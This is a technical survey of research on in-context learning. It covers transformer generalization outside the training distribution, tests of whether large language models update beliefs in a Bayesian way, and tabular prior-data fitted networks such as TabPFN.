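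Kwon and colleagues study a single layer of linear attention on regression tasks from two r-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other. In the simplest case, r = 1, every training vector lies on one of two perpendicular lines, and a test vector can lie on any line between them, where it would have had zero probability in training. They prove that the layer's excess error can still be arbitrarily small at every angle if the prompts are long enough. For r = 5, no noise and targets with a variance of 5, their condition guarantees an excess error below 0.1 with 540 examples.

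If training covers only one of the subspaces, the excess error for long prompts approaches

r sin²θ

where θ is the angle between the training and test subspaces. For r = 5, this is 1.25 at 30° and 5 at 90°, where the layer does no better than a constant prediction of zero. In effect, the trained layer estimates the coefficients and then projects them onto the training subspace, so it discards whatever part of the task lies outside.

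The relevant difference between the union of subspaces and the single Gaussian contrasted in the abstract is their span. The best weights for a linear attention layer depend on the training tasks only through the average products of the tasks' coefficients. A Gaussian that filled the plane evenly would give the same averages as two perpendicular lines, and so the same trained layer. The layer generalizes to the space between the lines because its weights can't encode that the training tasks left that space empty.

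A full transformer can represent more than linear attention, so it is a stronger test. Kwon and colleagues trained a six-layer GPT-2 model on 20-dimensional tasks with r = 5 and prompts of 150 noiseless examples. After training on two subspaces, the model's error approached zero at every angle between them. After training on one subspace, its error on long prompts matched the formula for linear attention. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend the single-subspace result to networks trained on several subspaces and tested outside their combined span. The error is then q sin²θ, where q is the dimension of the span, and GPT-2's error again matched the formula. They call this a fundamental limitation of in-context learning.

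That conclusion is too broad, because the exact Bayesian predictor in the 2025 experiment does not have this limitation. To avoid a degenerate distribution, Kwon and colleagues added a variance of 0.00001 to the training vectors in every direction, so every test vector is in the support of the prior, however improbable it is. Twenty noiseless examples in twenty dimensions determine the vector, so the exact predictor would find it at any angle to the training subspace. The fifteen directions outside that subspace contributed only about 0.00015 to a target variance of 5, so using them would barely have reduced GPT-2's training loss. GPT-2 fails because it departs from exact Bayesian prediction on prompts that hardly ever occur in training.

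### Why span does not explain the cap result

The cap experiment shows that training tasks can span the whole space without the network generalizing to the whole sphere. Even a very narrow cap contains ten linearly independent vectors, which span all ten dimensions, but networks trained on caps below 120° failed on tasks outside them.

The linear attention theory suggests one reason a narrow cap might be insufficient. Vectors in a 15° cap vary very little in directions perpendicular to v, with an average squared coefficient of only about 0.006 in each. After training on prompts with 50 noiseless examples, the best linear attention layer would recover only about 23% of a coefficient in such a direction. This agrees with the alignment theory of Letey and colleagues, in which errors are larger in directions where training tasks varied less.

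But the same layer, trained near v, would do equally well near −v, on the opposite side of the sphere. Its predictions are linear in the targets, so reversing the sign of every target reverses the sign of its prediction, and the expected error on −w is the same as on w. The transformers trained on narrow caps did poorly near −v, so they had learned something about the sign of the task that linear attention can't learn. Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that the task distribution used by Goddard and colleagues was not amenable to theoretical analysis. Their own theory covers only training tasks with a mean of zero, and a cap narrower than the whole sphere has a nonzero mean.

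Lying in the span of the training vectors seems closer to a necessary condition for solving a task than a sufficient one. Goddard and colleagues report that transformers tested by Hill and colleagues (2025) failed on vectors orthogonal to those in training. Goddard and colleagues suggest this is because the inner product, their measure of similarity between tasks, is zero. But their own networks solved tasks orthogonal to the centre of the cap, and even tasks with a negative inner product. A better explanation is that vectors orthogonal to every training vector lie outside the training span.

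### Combinations of familiar functions

The idea of a span also applies to functions. Kwon and colleagues trained GPT-2 on prompts that each used a multiple of one of three cosines, cos(πx), cos(2πx) or cos(3πx). The network had negligible error on weighted combinations of all three. A network trained on the first cosine alone failed on the others. They found the same pattern with three Hermite polynomials of different degrees.

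An earlier experiment with combinations of familiar functions gave the opposite result. In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) trained a 12-layer transformer on an equal mixture of linear functions and sinusoids of one variable. The model predicted well when the prompt came from either class. On weighted sums of the two, its predictions were reasonable only when one part dominated. When both contributed substantially, the predictions became erratic, with no apparent basis in the examples.

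These sums are also in the span of the training functions, so span can't be the whole explanation. One difference is that the three cosines have fixed frequencies, so fitting any combination of them is ordinary linear regression on three known features, and one procedure can estimate all three coefficients at once. In the experiments by Yadlowsky and colleagues, the sinusoids' frequencies changed from prompt to prompt. To fit a sum, a network has to infer the frequency while also separating out the linear part, and training never required it to do both at once.

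Without noise, a few examples from the sum of a linear function and a sinusoid also rule out every function in the training mixture, so the Bayesian prediction is undefined. A network trained only on linear functions still gave sensible predictions, close to the best-fitting straight line. A network trained on both classes could also predict sinusoids, but its predictions for the sum were less stable.

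The transformers of Yadlowsky and colleagues did better with mixtures of linear functions. In 20 dimensions, half of the training functions had 20 nonzero coefficients and half had only two. After 16 examples, the network did as well on each kind as a network trained on that kind alone. On functions with three to seven nonzero coefficients, its predictions fell between those of the two specialized networks, with no loss of accuracy. These predictions resemble Bayesian averaging but differ from those of the exact posterior. Sixteen noiseless examples from a function with four nonzero coefficients rule out every function with two, so the exact predictor would put all its weight on functions with 20.

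Some of the failures occurred on tasks inside the prior's support. The frequencies of the training sinusoids came from a gamma distribution with a mean of 1, and fewer than one in ten million lay below 0.01 or above 5. Training on a billion functions would have included at most about a hundred of these. The network predicted well at moderately unusual frequencies but much worse at extreme ones. An exact Bayesian predictor could identify an extreme frequency from enough noiseless examples, because the prior density there is small but positive.

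### New function classes

A network may also be tested on a function that no combination of its training functions can match. In *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained one GPT-2 model on linear functions of 20 inputs, one on weighted sums of squared inputs, and one on two-layer neural networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. They then tested each model on the other two classes.

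With enough examples, each model behaved as if it had chosen the closest task from its training. Its error approached that of a function from its training class fitted to the prompt by gradient descent. For example, the model trained on linear functions responded to quadratic data much as a fitted linear function would.

The linear model's errors also peaked at exactly 20 examples. With 20 examples in 20 dimensions, a linear function can fit any targets exactly, but fitting quadratic targets this way often requires very large coefficients. Additional examples make an exact fit impossible and bring the error down again. This peak is a known feature of least squares, so it is good evidence that the network was running a similar procedure.

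After the twentieth example, the exact Bayesian prediction is undefined, but least squares still gives one, and so did the transformer. It had learned a procedure that also works on prompts that could not have occurred in training, though the procedure still returned only linear functions.

Wang and colleagues also trained a model on all three classes and tested it on square roots, cubic functions, sums of linear and quadratic functions, and neural networks with sigmoid units. The model did about as well on each as the best of the three single-class models, which was always the one trained on ReLU networks. Training on more varied tasks from the same classes did not help the models learn new classes.

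Their explanation of this selection uses a prior that is a mixture of Gaussian clusters of linear functions, each with its own distribution of inputs. For two clusters α and β with prior weights π_α and π_β, the ratio of posterior weights is

(π_α/π_β) exp(Ψ_μ + Ψ_w)

Ψ_μ measures how much better the prompt's inputs match α than β, and Ψ_w measures how much better α's functions fit the targets. Wang and colleagues prove that, under some assumptions about the prompt, Ψ_w can't be negative if α has the lower error on it. Evidence from the inputs is limited because the average input also varies within each cluster. If the test inputs are centred at distance 1 from α's centre and 2 from β's, and the variance of that average is 1, the inputs of even an infinitely long prompt multiply the odds for α by only e^1.5, or about 4.5. The result describes the exact posterior for this mixture, and the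 numerical checks use the formula for that posterior, so neither proves that the GPT-2 models select functions the same way.

Another experiment tested new labels and a new rule separately. The correct label depended on w·x, which determined each input's group, and on an offset that changed the labels for the whole prompt. A network could estimate w and then copy the label of an example from the query's group. After training on enough different offsets, a network succeeded with labels that had not appeared in training. When Wang and colleagues replaced w·x with a quadratic function, it failed even though the right label was in the prompt. The network had learned to copy arbitrary labels but could group inputs only by a linear rule.

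Some evidence on new function classes is positive. Panwar and colleagues report that transformers can learn to generalize to function classes absent from pretraining, and that they depart from the Bayesian predictor when they do so.

A model may fail on a new task for reasons other than the task's novelty. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) includes a control experiment on parity, in which the answer depends on whether a hidden set of bits contains an odd number of ones. The transformers had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. They trained on half of the 1,024 possible ten-bit inputs and were tested on the same parity tasks with the other half. Even so, they struggled as the number of tasks increased. Poor results on new hidden sets would therefore be weak evidence about generalization unless the network could first solve the familiar ones.

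### Shifted inputs

If only the distribution of inputs changes, the exact Bayesian predictor stays the same, so any added gap between its predictions and the network's comes from the network. Evidence on how well networks handle such changes is mixed. Kwon and colleagues report that Garg and colleagues found transformers robust to several changes in the inputs, including differences between the examples and the query. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2024) concluded that a linear attention layer tolerates new tasks and queries well but not a new distribution of example inputs. Goddard and colleagues report that Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023) also found failures in transformers, and suggest that the training inputs may have been too uniform.

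To test this, Goddard and colleagues reversed their main experiment, drawing the inputs from a cap and the tasks from the whole sphere. Generalization to inputs outside the cap began at about 105°, but the results were much noisier than those for tasks. The researchers suggest the difference may arise because the network sees the inputs directly but has to infer the task.

### Conditions for each outcome

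The results fall into four groups, which depend on how the training tasks vary and on what the test task requires:

| Outcome | Conditions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest familiar task | Training teaches a fitting procedure for one class, and the test function is outside that class | Linear models on quadratic data (Wang and colleagues) or on a line plus a cosine (Yadlowsky and colleagues) |
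| Partial transfer | The test task changes something that varied in training and keeps the rest familiar | New labels with a linear rule (Wang and colleagues); shorter vectors from a 45° cap (Goddard and colleagues) |
| General algorithm | One procedure solves both training and test tasks, and training covers enough directions and enough tasks | Caps above 120° (Goddard and colleagues); sums of fixed cosines (Kwon and colleagues) |
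| Breakdown | The test task needs a procedure that training did not require, or produces prompts that training almost never did | Lines plus sinusoids and extreme frequencies (Yadlowsky and colleagues) |

Goddard and colleagues and Wang and colleagues disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they mean different things by "out of distribution." Goddard and colleagues test linear tasks from a part of the sphere not covered in training, while Wang and colleagues train on linear functions and test on quadratic ones. Least squares solves every linear task on the sphere, so a network that learns it from part of the sphere can use it on the rest. But this procedure can't return a quadratic function, however many linear tasks the network trains on.

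It is less clear when a network learns a general algorithm and when it breaks down. Fixed features seem to explain why networks could fit sums of cosines but not sums of lines and sinusoids, but the two experiments also differed in their networks, training and functions. A direct test would train several networks with the same architecture on lines and sinusoids, fixing the sinusoids' frequency for the first network and widening the range of frequencies for each later one. If fixed features are the explanation, the first network should fit sums of lines and sinusoids, and later networks should begin to fail as the range widens, even though the sums remain in the span of the training functions.

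## Tests on large language models

Researchers can't write down a large language model's prior over tasks, so they can't compute the model's exact posterior predictive distribution. They also can't be certain that a test task is outside the prior, because they can't verify that the task never occurred in the pretraining text. They can still test consequences of the Bayesian account that hold for a wide class of priors.

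### Exchangeability and the martingale property

A Bayesian predictor that models flips as independent tosses of one coin with unknown bias gives every order of the same results the same probability, a property called exchangeability. Under a uniform prior over the bias, the sequence heads, heads, tails has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, and the sequence heads, tails, heads has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

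The martingale property follows from exchangeability and concerns flips that have not happened yet. Given the flips so far, heads must be equally probable on the next flip and on every later one. Equivalently, the current prediction must equal the average prediction after one more flip, if that flip comes from the predictor's own distribution. After heads, heads, tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of 0.6. Another head would raise this to 0.667 and a tail would lower it to 0.5, and

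0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6

The property holds for any prior over coins, so a researcher can run the test without knowing the prior. For example, the predictor whose prior includes only the 0.2 and 0.8 coins gives 0.68 after the same flips. Its prediction would become 0.765 after a head and 0.5 after a tail, and these again average to 0.68 when weighted by the predicted probabilities of a head and a tail.

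Passing the test proves little, since a predictor that always answers 0.5 also passes. A failure must also be interpreted carefully, because the property assumes that the flips are independent once the task is known. Suppose a Bayesian predictor is certain that a source switches sides 90% of the time. After a head, it gives heads a probability of 0.1 on the next flip and 0.82 on the one after that. Its inference is exact, but it violates both properties. A violation therefore rules out Bayesian inference over sources of independent examples, but not over every kind of text. For example, the prompts that Xie and colleagues used are not exchangeable under their pretraining distribution.

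### Drift in generated sequences

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) ran the test on Llama-2, Mistral, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They gave a model a list of data points and let it continue the list many times, feeding each generated value back as input. They compared the average value at early and late positions in the continuations, and checked whether a generated value was as strongly related to later values as to the one right after it. They then compared the results with 95% intervals from a reference Bayesian model that continued the same data.

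With 50 coin flips in the prompt, most models stayed within the intervals over continuations of 25 flips. GPT-4 was the main exception, on coins with biases of 0.3 and 0.5. Violations were more frequent over continuations of 100 flips. The largest GPT-3 did better than GPT-3.5, which did better than GPT-4. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the further training that makes models follow requests, may explain this order.

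Violations were clearer on other data. When the prompt contained 100 numbers from a Gaussian with mean −1 and variance 1, every model in the main comparison except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the reference over 50 generated numbers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the test on a clinical task written in ordinary words, in which 30% of patients without a symptom and 70% of those with it had a disease. The prompt for that task contained 80 patients.

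A further check measured how much a model's continuations differed from one another. For a Bayesian predictor, this spread reflects uncertainty about the coin's bias, and four times as much data should roughly halve it. The spread fell too slowly for Llama-2 and GPT-3.5, while Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the Bayesian rate. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

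The choice of reference prior is not a serious weakness. In one coin experiment, replacing the uniform prior with one that strongly favoured one side changed the intervals by only about 0.0001. Long continuations are harder to interpret because small errors accumulate. With a 1% chance of error at each step, a model makes at least one error in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. For this reason, Falck and colleagues kept the continuations short and removed outliers. The violations on short Gaussian and clinical continuations are therefore the stronger evidence against exact Bayesian prediction. They don't show that the models learn badly from examples, nor do they rule out a Bayesian account in which the model assigns some probability to a list of numbers in a document not being a series of independent draws.

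### The cost of order effects

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly exchangeable but argue that this is the wrong standard. Log loss penalizes a model for the probability it gives to the next symbol in the order it actually receives, and not for what it would have predicted in another order. For a Bayesian prediction b that ignores order, they split the average loss over orders into two parts:

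average of KL(b‖q_order) = KL(b‖q̄) + J

Here q_order is the model's prediction for one order, and q̄ is its average over orders. J is the average extra loss from using one order instead of q̄, and it can't be negative. Suppose b is 0.6, and the model predicts 0.7 for one order and 0.5 for the other. Then q̄ is exactly right, and J is only 0.021 nats even though the two predictions differ by 20 percentage points.

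The researchers measured the loss of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After 256 flips, the models' predictions had a KL divergence from the Bayesian prediction of 0.020 and 0.011 bits, respectively. By the 1/(2n) approximation, not knowing the coin's bias adds only about 0.003 bits to an exact Bayesian predictor's loss at that point. The smaller model's divergence is seven times as large, so it predicts about as well as an exact Bayesian predictor that has seen only about 30 flips.

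Order effects account for most of that gap. When Chlon and colleagues averaged the predictions over many orders, the divergence fell to 0.0022 and 0.0010 bits, though they took the KL divergence in the opposite direction for this comparison. The average over orders is therefore much closer to Bayesian than the model's answer to any one prompt, which is the claim in the paper's title. Outside coin flips, the benefit of averaging depended heavily on the model and the task. On 1,200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, averaging over 16 orders lowered the smaller Qwen model's loss by only 0.0023 nats. On questions with unordered pieces of evidence, averaging lowered the loss by 0.104 nats per token for that model but by 0.0098 for Llama-3.1-8B.

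A comparison with non-Bayesian rules is less convincing. The Qwen models' predictions were much closer to the Bayesian prediction than to the raw frequencies, especially after few examples. But raw frequencies are a weak baseline because they give zero probability to any symbol that has not appeared. When the Bayesian prediction was compared with Laplace's rule, the difference was small and neither was consistently closer to the models' predictions. Chlon and colleagues reply that Laplace's rule is itself Bayesian, but this means the test can't distinguish posterior inference from counting with a small correction.

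Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin flips with different ways of marking position. Only the networks with position markings were sensitive to order. They conclude that the encoding, not the architecture, causes the failure of exchangeability. However, the network's output stage ignored order unless positions were marked, so the invariance was built in. A second intervention, on a pretrained Qwen model, is more informative. Resetting the positions within each example cut the variance between orders by a factor of 21 on a Bayesian prediction task and raised the loss slightly. On a task where the first example carried special information, the same change raised the loss from 0.12 to 0.66. Tracking position is useful for a model that also has to handle ordered text.

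Chlon and colleagues show that order effects are compatible with a low average loss, but they explicitly give up the claim that Falck and colleagues tested. A low one-step loss is also compatible with drift in long continuations. If the gap stayed at 0.020 bits per flip, it would add up to 2 bits over a hundred flips, so the model's continuations could differ substantially from the Bayesian ones. Someone who needs only the next prediction may not notice the drift, but someone who uses a model to fill in the missing patients of a clinical trial may get an answer that depends on the order in which the model fills them in.

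### Repeated answers to one question

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, extended the martingale test to multiple-choice questions. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to answer one question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible, and recorded its probability for each option at every step. On a question from CommonsenseQA, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Inserting five seed answers sampled separately from the same model removed most of the early drift.

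Falck and colleagues found the opposite pattern in their coin experiments, where short continuations mostly passed and longer ones drifted. The two results may be compatible, because the coin prompts began with 50 observations while the multiple-choice runs began with none, so the first few answers in those runs changed the context a great deal.

A stable average is a weaker condition than the martingale property, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a model's first answer is A or B with equal probability, and its answers strictly alternate from then on. The average probability of A is 0.5 at every step. But after any A, the model assigns probability 1 to B for the next answer and probability 1 to A for the one after it, which violates the martingale property.

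The claim that the model settles into its "true" belief is also doubtful. On CommonsenseQA, asking the question directly gave 78.0% accuracy. Repeated answering gave 50.0% without seeds and 78.0% with five seeds. Kim and colleagues argue from the law of total expectation that seeding leaves the average final belief unchanged. But that argument requires the seeds to come from the distribution of answers to the repeated-answer prompt, whereas they come from answers to the plain question. Finite runs may explain part of the 28-point difference, but a gap that large is hard to reconcile with an unchanged average belief.

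The researchers also fine-tuned models so that their early predictions matched their later ones, which greatly reduced drift in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. On CommonsenseQA, fine-tuning with five seeds also reduced the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, from 0.107 with direct questions to 0.067. On a science test, however, the error rose from 0.125 to 0.194 with one seed. Fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to satisfy the property better, but not that pretraining had already produced Bayesian inference. A model whose predictions never changed would minimize drift just as well. The reply therefore establishes that some violations are temporary and removable, but it does not refute Falck and colleagues' findings.

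### Coins and short memories

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, interpret coin-flip predictions more favourably. They directly measured the probabilities that open models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B, assigned to "heads" and "tails". Before seeing any flips, every model favoured heads. Three example flips brought the predictions much closer to the coin's true bias, but they still did not fully match it after 100.

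To study the updates, Gupta and colleagues used sequences of 50 flips from a 0.75 coin followed by 50 from a 0.25 coin. They fitted a rule with running counts a for heads and b for tails, which predicts a/(a + b). Before each new flip is counted, the rule multiplies both counts by γ. At γ = 1 this is ordinary Bayesian updating. At smaller values old flips fade, and the total weight of past flips can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which gives an effective memory:

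| Model | Fitted γ | Effective memory (flips) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.47 | 1.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.91 | 11.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.49 | 2.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, instruction-tuned | 0.31 | 1.4 |
| Phi-2 | 0.88 | 8.2 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 1.5 |

The fitted values conflict with Gupta and colleagues' view that the discount is slight and that most deviations come from poor priors rather than faulty updates. At γ = 0.88, the starting counts keep only 8% of their weight after 20 flips, so under this rule the prior can't explain errors that remain after 100. A memory of two flips is also a drastic departure from Bayesian updating for a fixed coin. But this coin changed, and a Bayesian predictor that expected changes would also discount old flips, so the short memory is less clearly irrational here.

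The discounted rule also shows that a predictor can pass the martingale test without being exchangeable. With starting counts of one head and one tail and γ set to 0.5, the rule gives heads a probability of 0.4375 after heads, heads, tails and 0.8125 after tails, heads, heads, so it is far from exchangeable. Yet it satisfies the martingale property exactly. From 0.4375, another head would raise the prediction to 0.719 and a tail would lower it to 0.219, and the average weighted by the predicted probabilities is again 0.4375. A model with a very short memory could therefore pass Falck and colleagues' checks of average drift.

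In the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, model size made little difference to learning from coin flips, and the largest model was often slightly worse. Supplying the counts of heads and tails is one way to separate poor memory from poor updating. *BayesBench* (2026) includes a prompt that presents each flip in its own conversation turn and gives these totals before the model makes a prediction.

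### Updating beliefs about ordinary statements

Most prompts have no known correct posterior, but a model's own probabilities can still be checked against each other. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, compared pairs of candidate statements, such as "My favourite author is Jane Austen" and the same sentence with Shakespeare. The evidence might be that the speaker prefers social observers. For candidates c₁ and c₂ and evidence x, Bayes' rule requires

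log [P(c₁ | x) / P(c₂ | x)] − log [P(c₁) / P(c₂)] = log [P(x | c₁) / P(x | c₂)]

The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the model's observed change in log odds and the change that its own likelihoods imply. It is computed over 6,460 combinations of candidates, evidence and conversation history in ten categories.

The correlation coefficient was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, and it rose with the logarithm of model size (r = 0.91). But correlation ignores the size of the updates, so a model that always updated half as far as Bayes' rule requires would still score 1. Every model updated too little, with slopes between about 0.3 and 0.5 in the reported comparisons. At the Qwen model's slope of 0.48, evidence that should multiply the odds by 7.4 would multiply them by about 2.6.

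Imran and colleagues do not explain this under-updating. Part of it may come from measurement, because noise in the likelihoods lowers a fitted slope even if the underlying updates are correct. The probability of a sentence also depends on its wording, not only its content. The study covers only pretrained models of up to 14 billion parameters, so its trend cannot be assumed to hold for current instruction-tuned systems.

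He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested beliefs that change while a model reasons. A separate model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the expressed belief from 0 to 1 at different points. The researchers then fitted

change in belief = constant + M × earlier belief

M is zero if the earlier belief doesn't predict the direction of change. A positive M means confident beliefs tend to become more confident. At M = 0.1, a belief that starts at 0.8 rises by 0.05 more, on average, than one that starts at 0.3.

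They tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two Llama 4 models on forecasting questions, disputed opinions from an online forum, and decisions on conference papers. With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instruction and subject. It averaged 0.04 on forecasts, 0.10 on opinions and 0.09 on papers. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Higher absolute scores were correlated with worse forecasts. This suggests that M captures something harmful, but a correlation across set-ups doesn't establish the cause.

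The martingale property applies only to evidence drawn from the predictor's own distribution. If an experimenter always flips the 0.8 coin, the two-coin Bayesian will predictably raise its prediction from 0.5, even though it updates correctly. This objection is weaker when the model writes the reasoning itself. Random errors in the ratings don't explain the positive scores, since errors in the earlier rating push M downwards. A systematic error could explain them, however. If models state their first view cautiously and their conclusion firmly, the ratings will move away from the middle even when the underlying prediction has not changed. The researchers report close agreement between raters, but this doesn't rule out such an error.

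### Training a model on Bayesian answers

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies a task with a known prior. A user has hidden preferences over four features of a flight, such as price and duration. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then sees which one the user prefers. An exact Bayesian assistant can compute its belief about the preferences after every round.

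The researchers compared two fine-tuned versions of Gemma-2 9B from earlier work. One was trained to copy the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its reasonable mistakes, and the other to give the user's true choices. On held-out conversations, the model trained on Bayesian answers agreed with the Bayesian assistant 84% of the time and the model trained on true choices 69%, while the original model was close to the chance level of 33%. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either fine-tuned model. When the model trained on Bayesian answers disagreed with the assistant, it gave an average probability of 52% to the assistant's second choice and 17% to its last. The other model gave 48% and 26%.

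The advantage of Bayesian answers is slightly surprising given the log-loss argument, because the best predictor of the user's true choices is also a posterior predictive distribution and would usually recommend the same flight as the assistant. With limited training, though, true choices are a noisier signal, because in early rounds they depend on preferences the conversation has not yet revealed, while the Bayesian answers depend only on information the model has.

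To look for beliefs inside the models, Tsvilodub and colleagues trained linear decoders on the internal activations. After four rounds, the decoded beliefs had a KL divergence of 0.25 from the assistant's in the model trained on Bayesian answers and 0.40 in the other model. Changing the encoded beliefs partly changed the recommendations, which is better evidence of such beliefs than decoding alone. However, a conversation's decoded belief error didn't predict how far the model's recommendation probabilities were from the assistant's. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can produce approximately Bayesian behaviour on one family of tasks. The original model performed near chance, which suggests that pretraining had not already produced this behaviour on those tasks.

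### Labels that contradict a familiar task

A dispute over how much labels matter began in 2022, when *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min et al.) replaced the correct labels in prompts with random ones. Accuracy on many classification and multiple-choice tasks fell only slightly, which suggested that examples mainly help a model recognize a task it already knows. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed the labels, so that a positive review was labeled negative. Small models mostly kept to the usual meaning, while the largest followed the reversed labels much more often. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) examined probabilities as well as accuracy. It found that labels affected predictions and that models could learn a new task, but that examples did not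 fully overcome preferences from pretraining.

These results fit the Bayesian account only under particular priors. If a predictor expects the usual label with probability 0.95 under the ordinary rule and 0.05 under the reversed rule, each reversed example favours the reversed rule by 19 to one, and five such examples overcome prior odds of a million to one against it. A predictor that keeps to the ordinary rule after many reversed examples must give the reversed rule an extremely small prior, expect very unreliable labels, or depart from Bayesian updating. If half of sixteen labels are right and half are wrong, the ordinary and reversed rules fit equally well and the prior decides between them. But those labels are about 600,000 times more probable if labels are random than under either rule. Min and colleagues' result is therefore consistent with Bayesian updating only if the predictor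 considers random labels very improbable beforehand or expects many wrong labels.

All three label studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so the model size at which reversed labels began to work can't be assumed to hold for current systems. In a more recent test of information that conflicts with a model's expectations, Gupta and colleagues told models that a coin landed on heads a stated percentage of the time. This had little effect on models without instruction tuning, which still gave heads a probability of about 60–80%, but showing them actual flips changed their estimates. Instruction-tuned models responded more to the statement, especially when it made one side certain. A biased coin is still a familiar kind of task, so this experiment doesn't show whether a model can infer an invented rule.

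ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark released in March 2026, tests whether a system can discover the invented rules of interactive environments. The best model at its release scored below 1%, but that score doesn't indicate how later systems will perform. A high score would show that a system can work out the rules of newly made environments, at least when those rules combine ideas that training may have covered. It would not show that in-context learning alone was responsible if the system also reasoned at length or had learned general exploration strategies through reinforcement learning.

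## Tabular models trained on synthetic priors and used on real data

TabPFN and TabICL are prior-data fitted networks that predict one column of a table from the others. Their prior, unlike a language model's, is a computer program that generates artificial tables. Users apply the models to real tables that the program did not generate, unlike in the regression experiments. The models are also in practical use. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the developer's report on the newest version of TabPFN, cites hundreds of published applications of the TabPFN family and millions of downloads.

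### Training TabPFN and TabICL

The TabPFN prior consists of structural causal models (Müller, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *Position*). For each table, the program draws a random graph and gives each node a function and a source of noise. It passes fresh noise through the graph for every row, then takes the columns and the target from randomly chosen nodes. For example, a small graph might generate a hidden number z for each row, set one column to 2z plus noise and another to tanh(z) plus noise, and label the row by whether z is positive. The network learns to predict the label of a query row from the labelled rows, which serve as its prompt.

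The mixture of generators differs between models. *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first TabPFN took half its tables from causal models and half from random neural networks. TabICL uses causal models built from neural networks for 70% of its tables and from decision trees for 30%. Its successor, TabICLv2, combines neural networks, trees, Gaussian processes and other functions within a single graph.

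TabPFN-3.5 handles up to a million rows and 6,000 columns, compared with 1,000 rows and 100 columns for the first version. Prior Labs also adjusted the model's prior to generate more realistic tables with many columns, columns with very many categories, and query rows from a different group than the labelled rows.

Sampling from such a prior is easy, but nobody can compute its exact posterior, for several reasons given by Hülskamp and colleagues. The likelihood of a table requires averaging over hidden nodes such as z, which has no closed form for nonlinear functions. Turning numbers into categories makes the likelihood jump, often to zero. TabICLv2 also discards tables whose target is too hard to predict, and the likelihood would have to account for that. Finally, the number of unknowns changes with the graph, which can have from 2 to 32 nodes in TabICLv2. Comparisons between the network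 and a sampled posterior, which found the two close on average, therefore had to use a simpler rule for generating labels.

### Results on real tables

According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), the 51 datasets in TabArena, a standard benchmark, were selected from 1,053 to represent real-world tables. Prior Labs reports that TabPFN-3.5 leads TabFM, a rival network from Google, by 84 Elo points and AutoGluon 1.6, a system that tunes and combines many models, by 130. On the usual Elo scale, these leads correspond to winning about 62% and 68% of comparisons. On TALENT, a collection of 300 datasets, TabPFN-3.5 beat TabICLv2 on 80% of the train–test splits.

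BeyondArena is a harder test because it includes datasets whose test rows come from a new group, such as another hospital, or from a later period. TabPFN-3.5 ranks first overall, but conventional neural networks tuned to each dataset do better on the grouped, temporal and large datasets. Among datasets with at most 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of these networks on grouped and temporal data. Many of the temporal datasets are large, so size, rather than change over time, may explain part of its deficit on them.

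These measurements come from the developer, Prior Labs. They also don't show how much the new prior helped, because the same release doubled the width of the network and changed how it encodes table cells.

### What accuracy leaves open

A network can predict a real table well because the task is in its prior, because a similar task is, or because the network generalizes beyond the prior. Its accuracy doesn't show which reason applies. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time but is missing from the prior, and the predictor gives heads a probability of 0.8. The predictor always guesses heads and is right 60% of the time, which is the best possible accuracy on that coin, although its log loss is 0.105 nats above the minimum. Log loss would reveal the error here only because the coin's true probability is known, which is not the case for a real table.

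Poor predictions don't mean that a table is outside the prior either. Müller and colleagues trained the original architecture for prior-data fitted networks on coins with random biases, then tested it on runs of heads of different lengths. Under a uniform prior, the probability of another head should be 0.75 after two heads and 0.95 after twenty. The network couldn't reproduce this increase, even though every coin was in its prior. Attention weights sum to one, so the average of identical examples is the same however many there are. The second version of TabPFN works around this by adding random noise columns.

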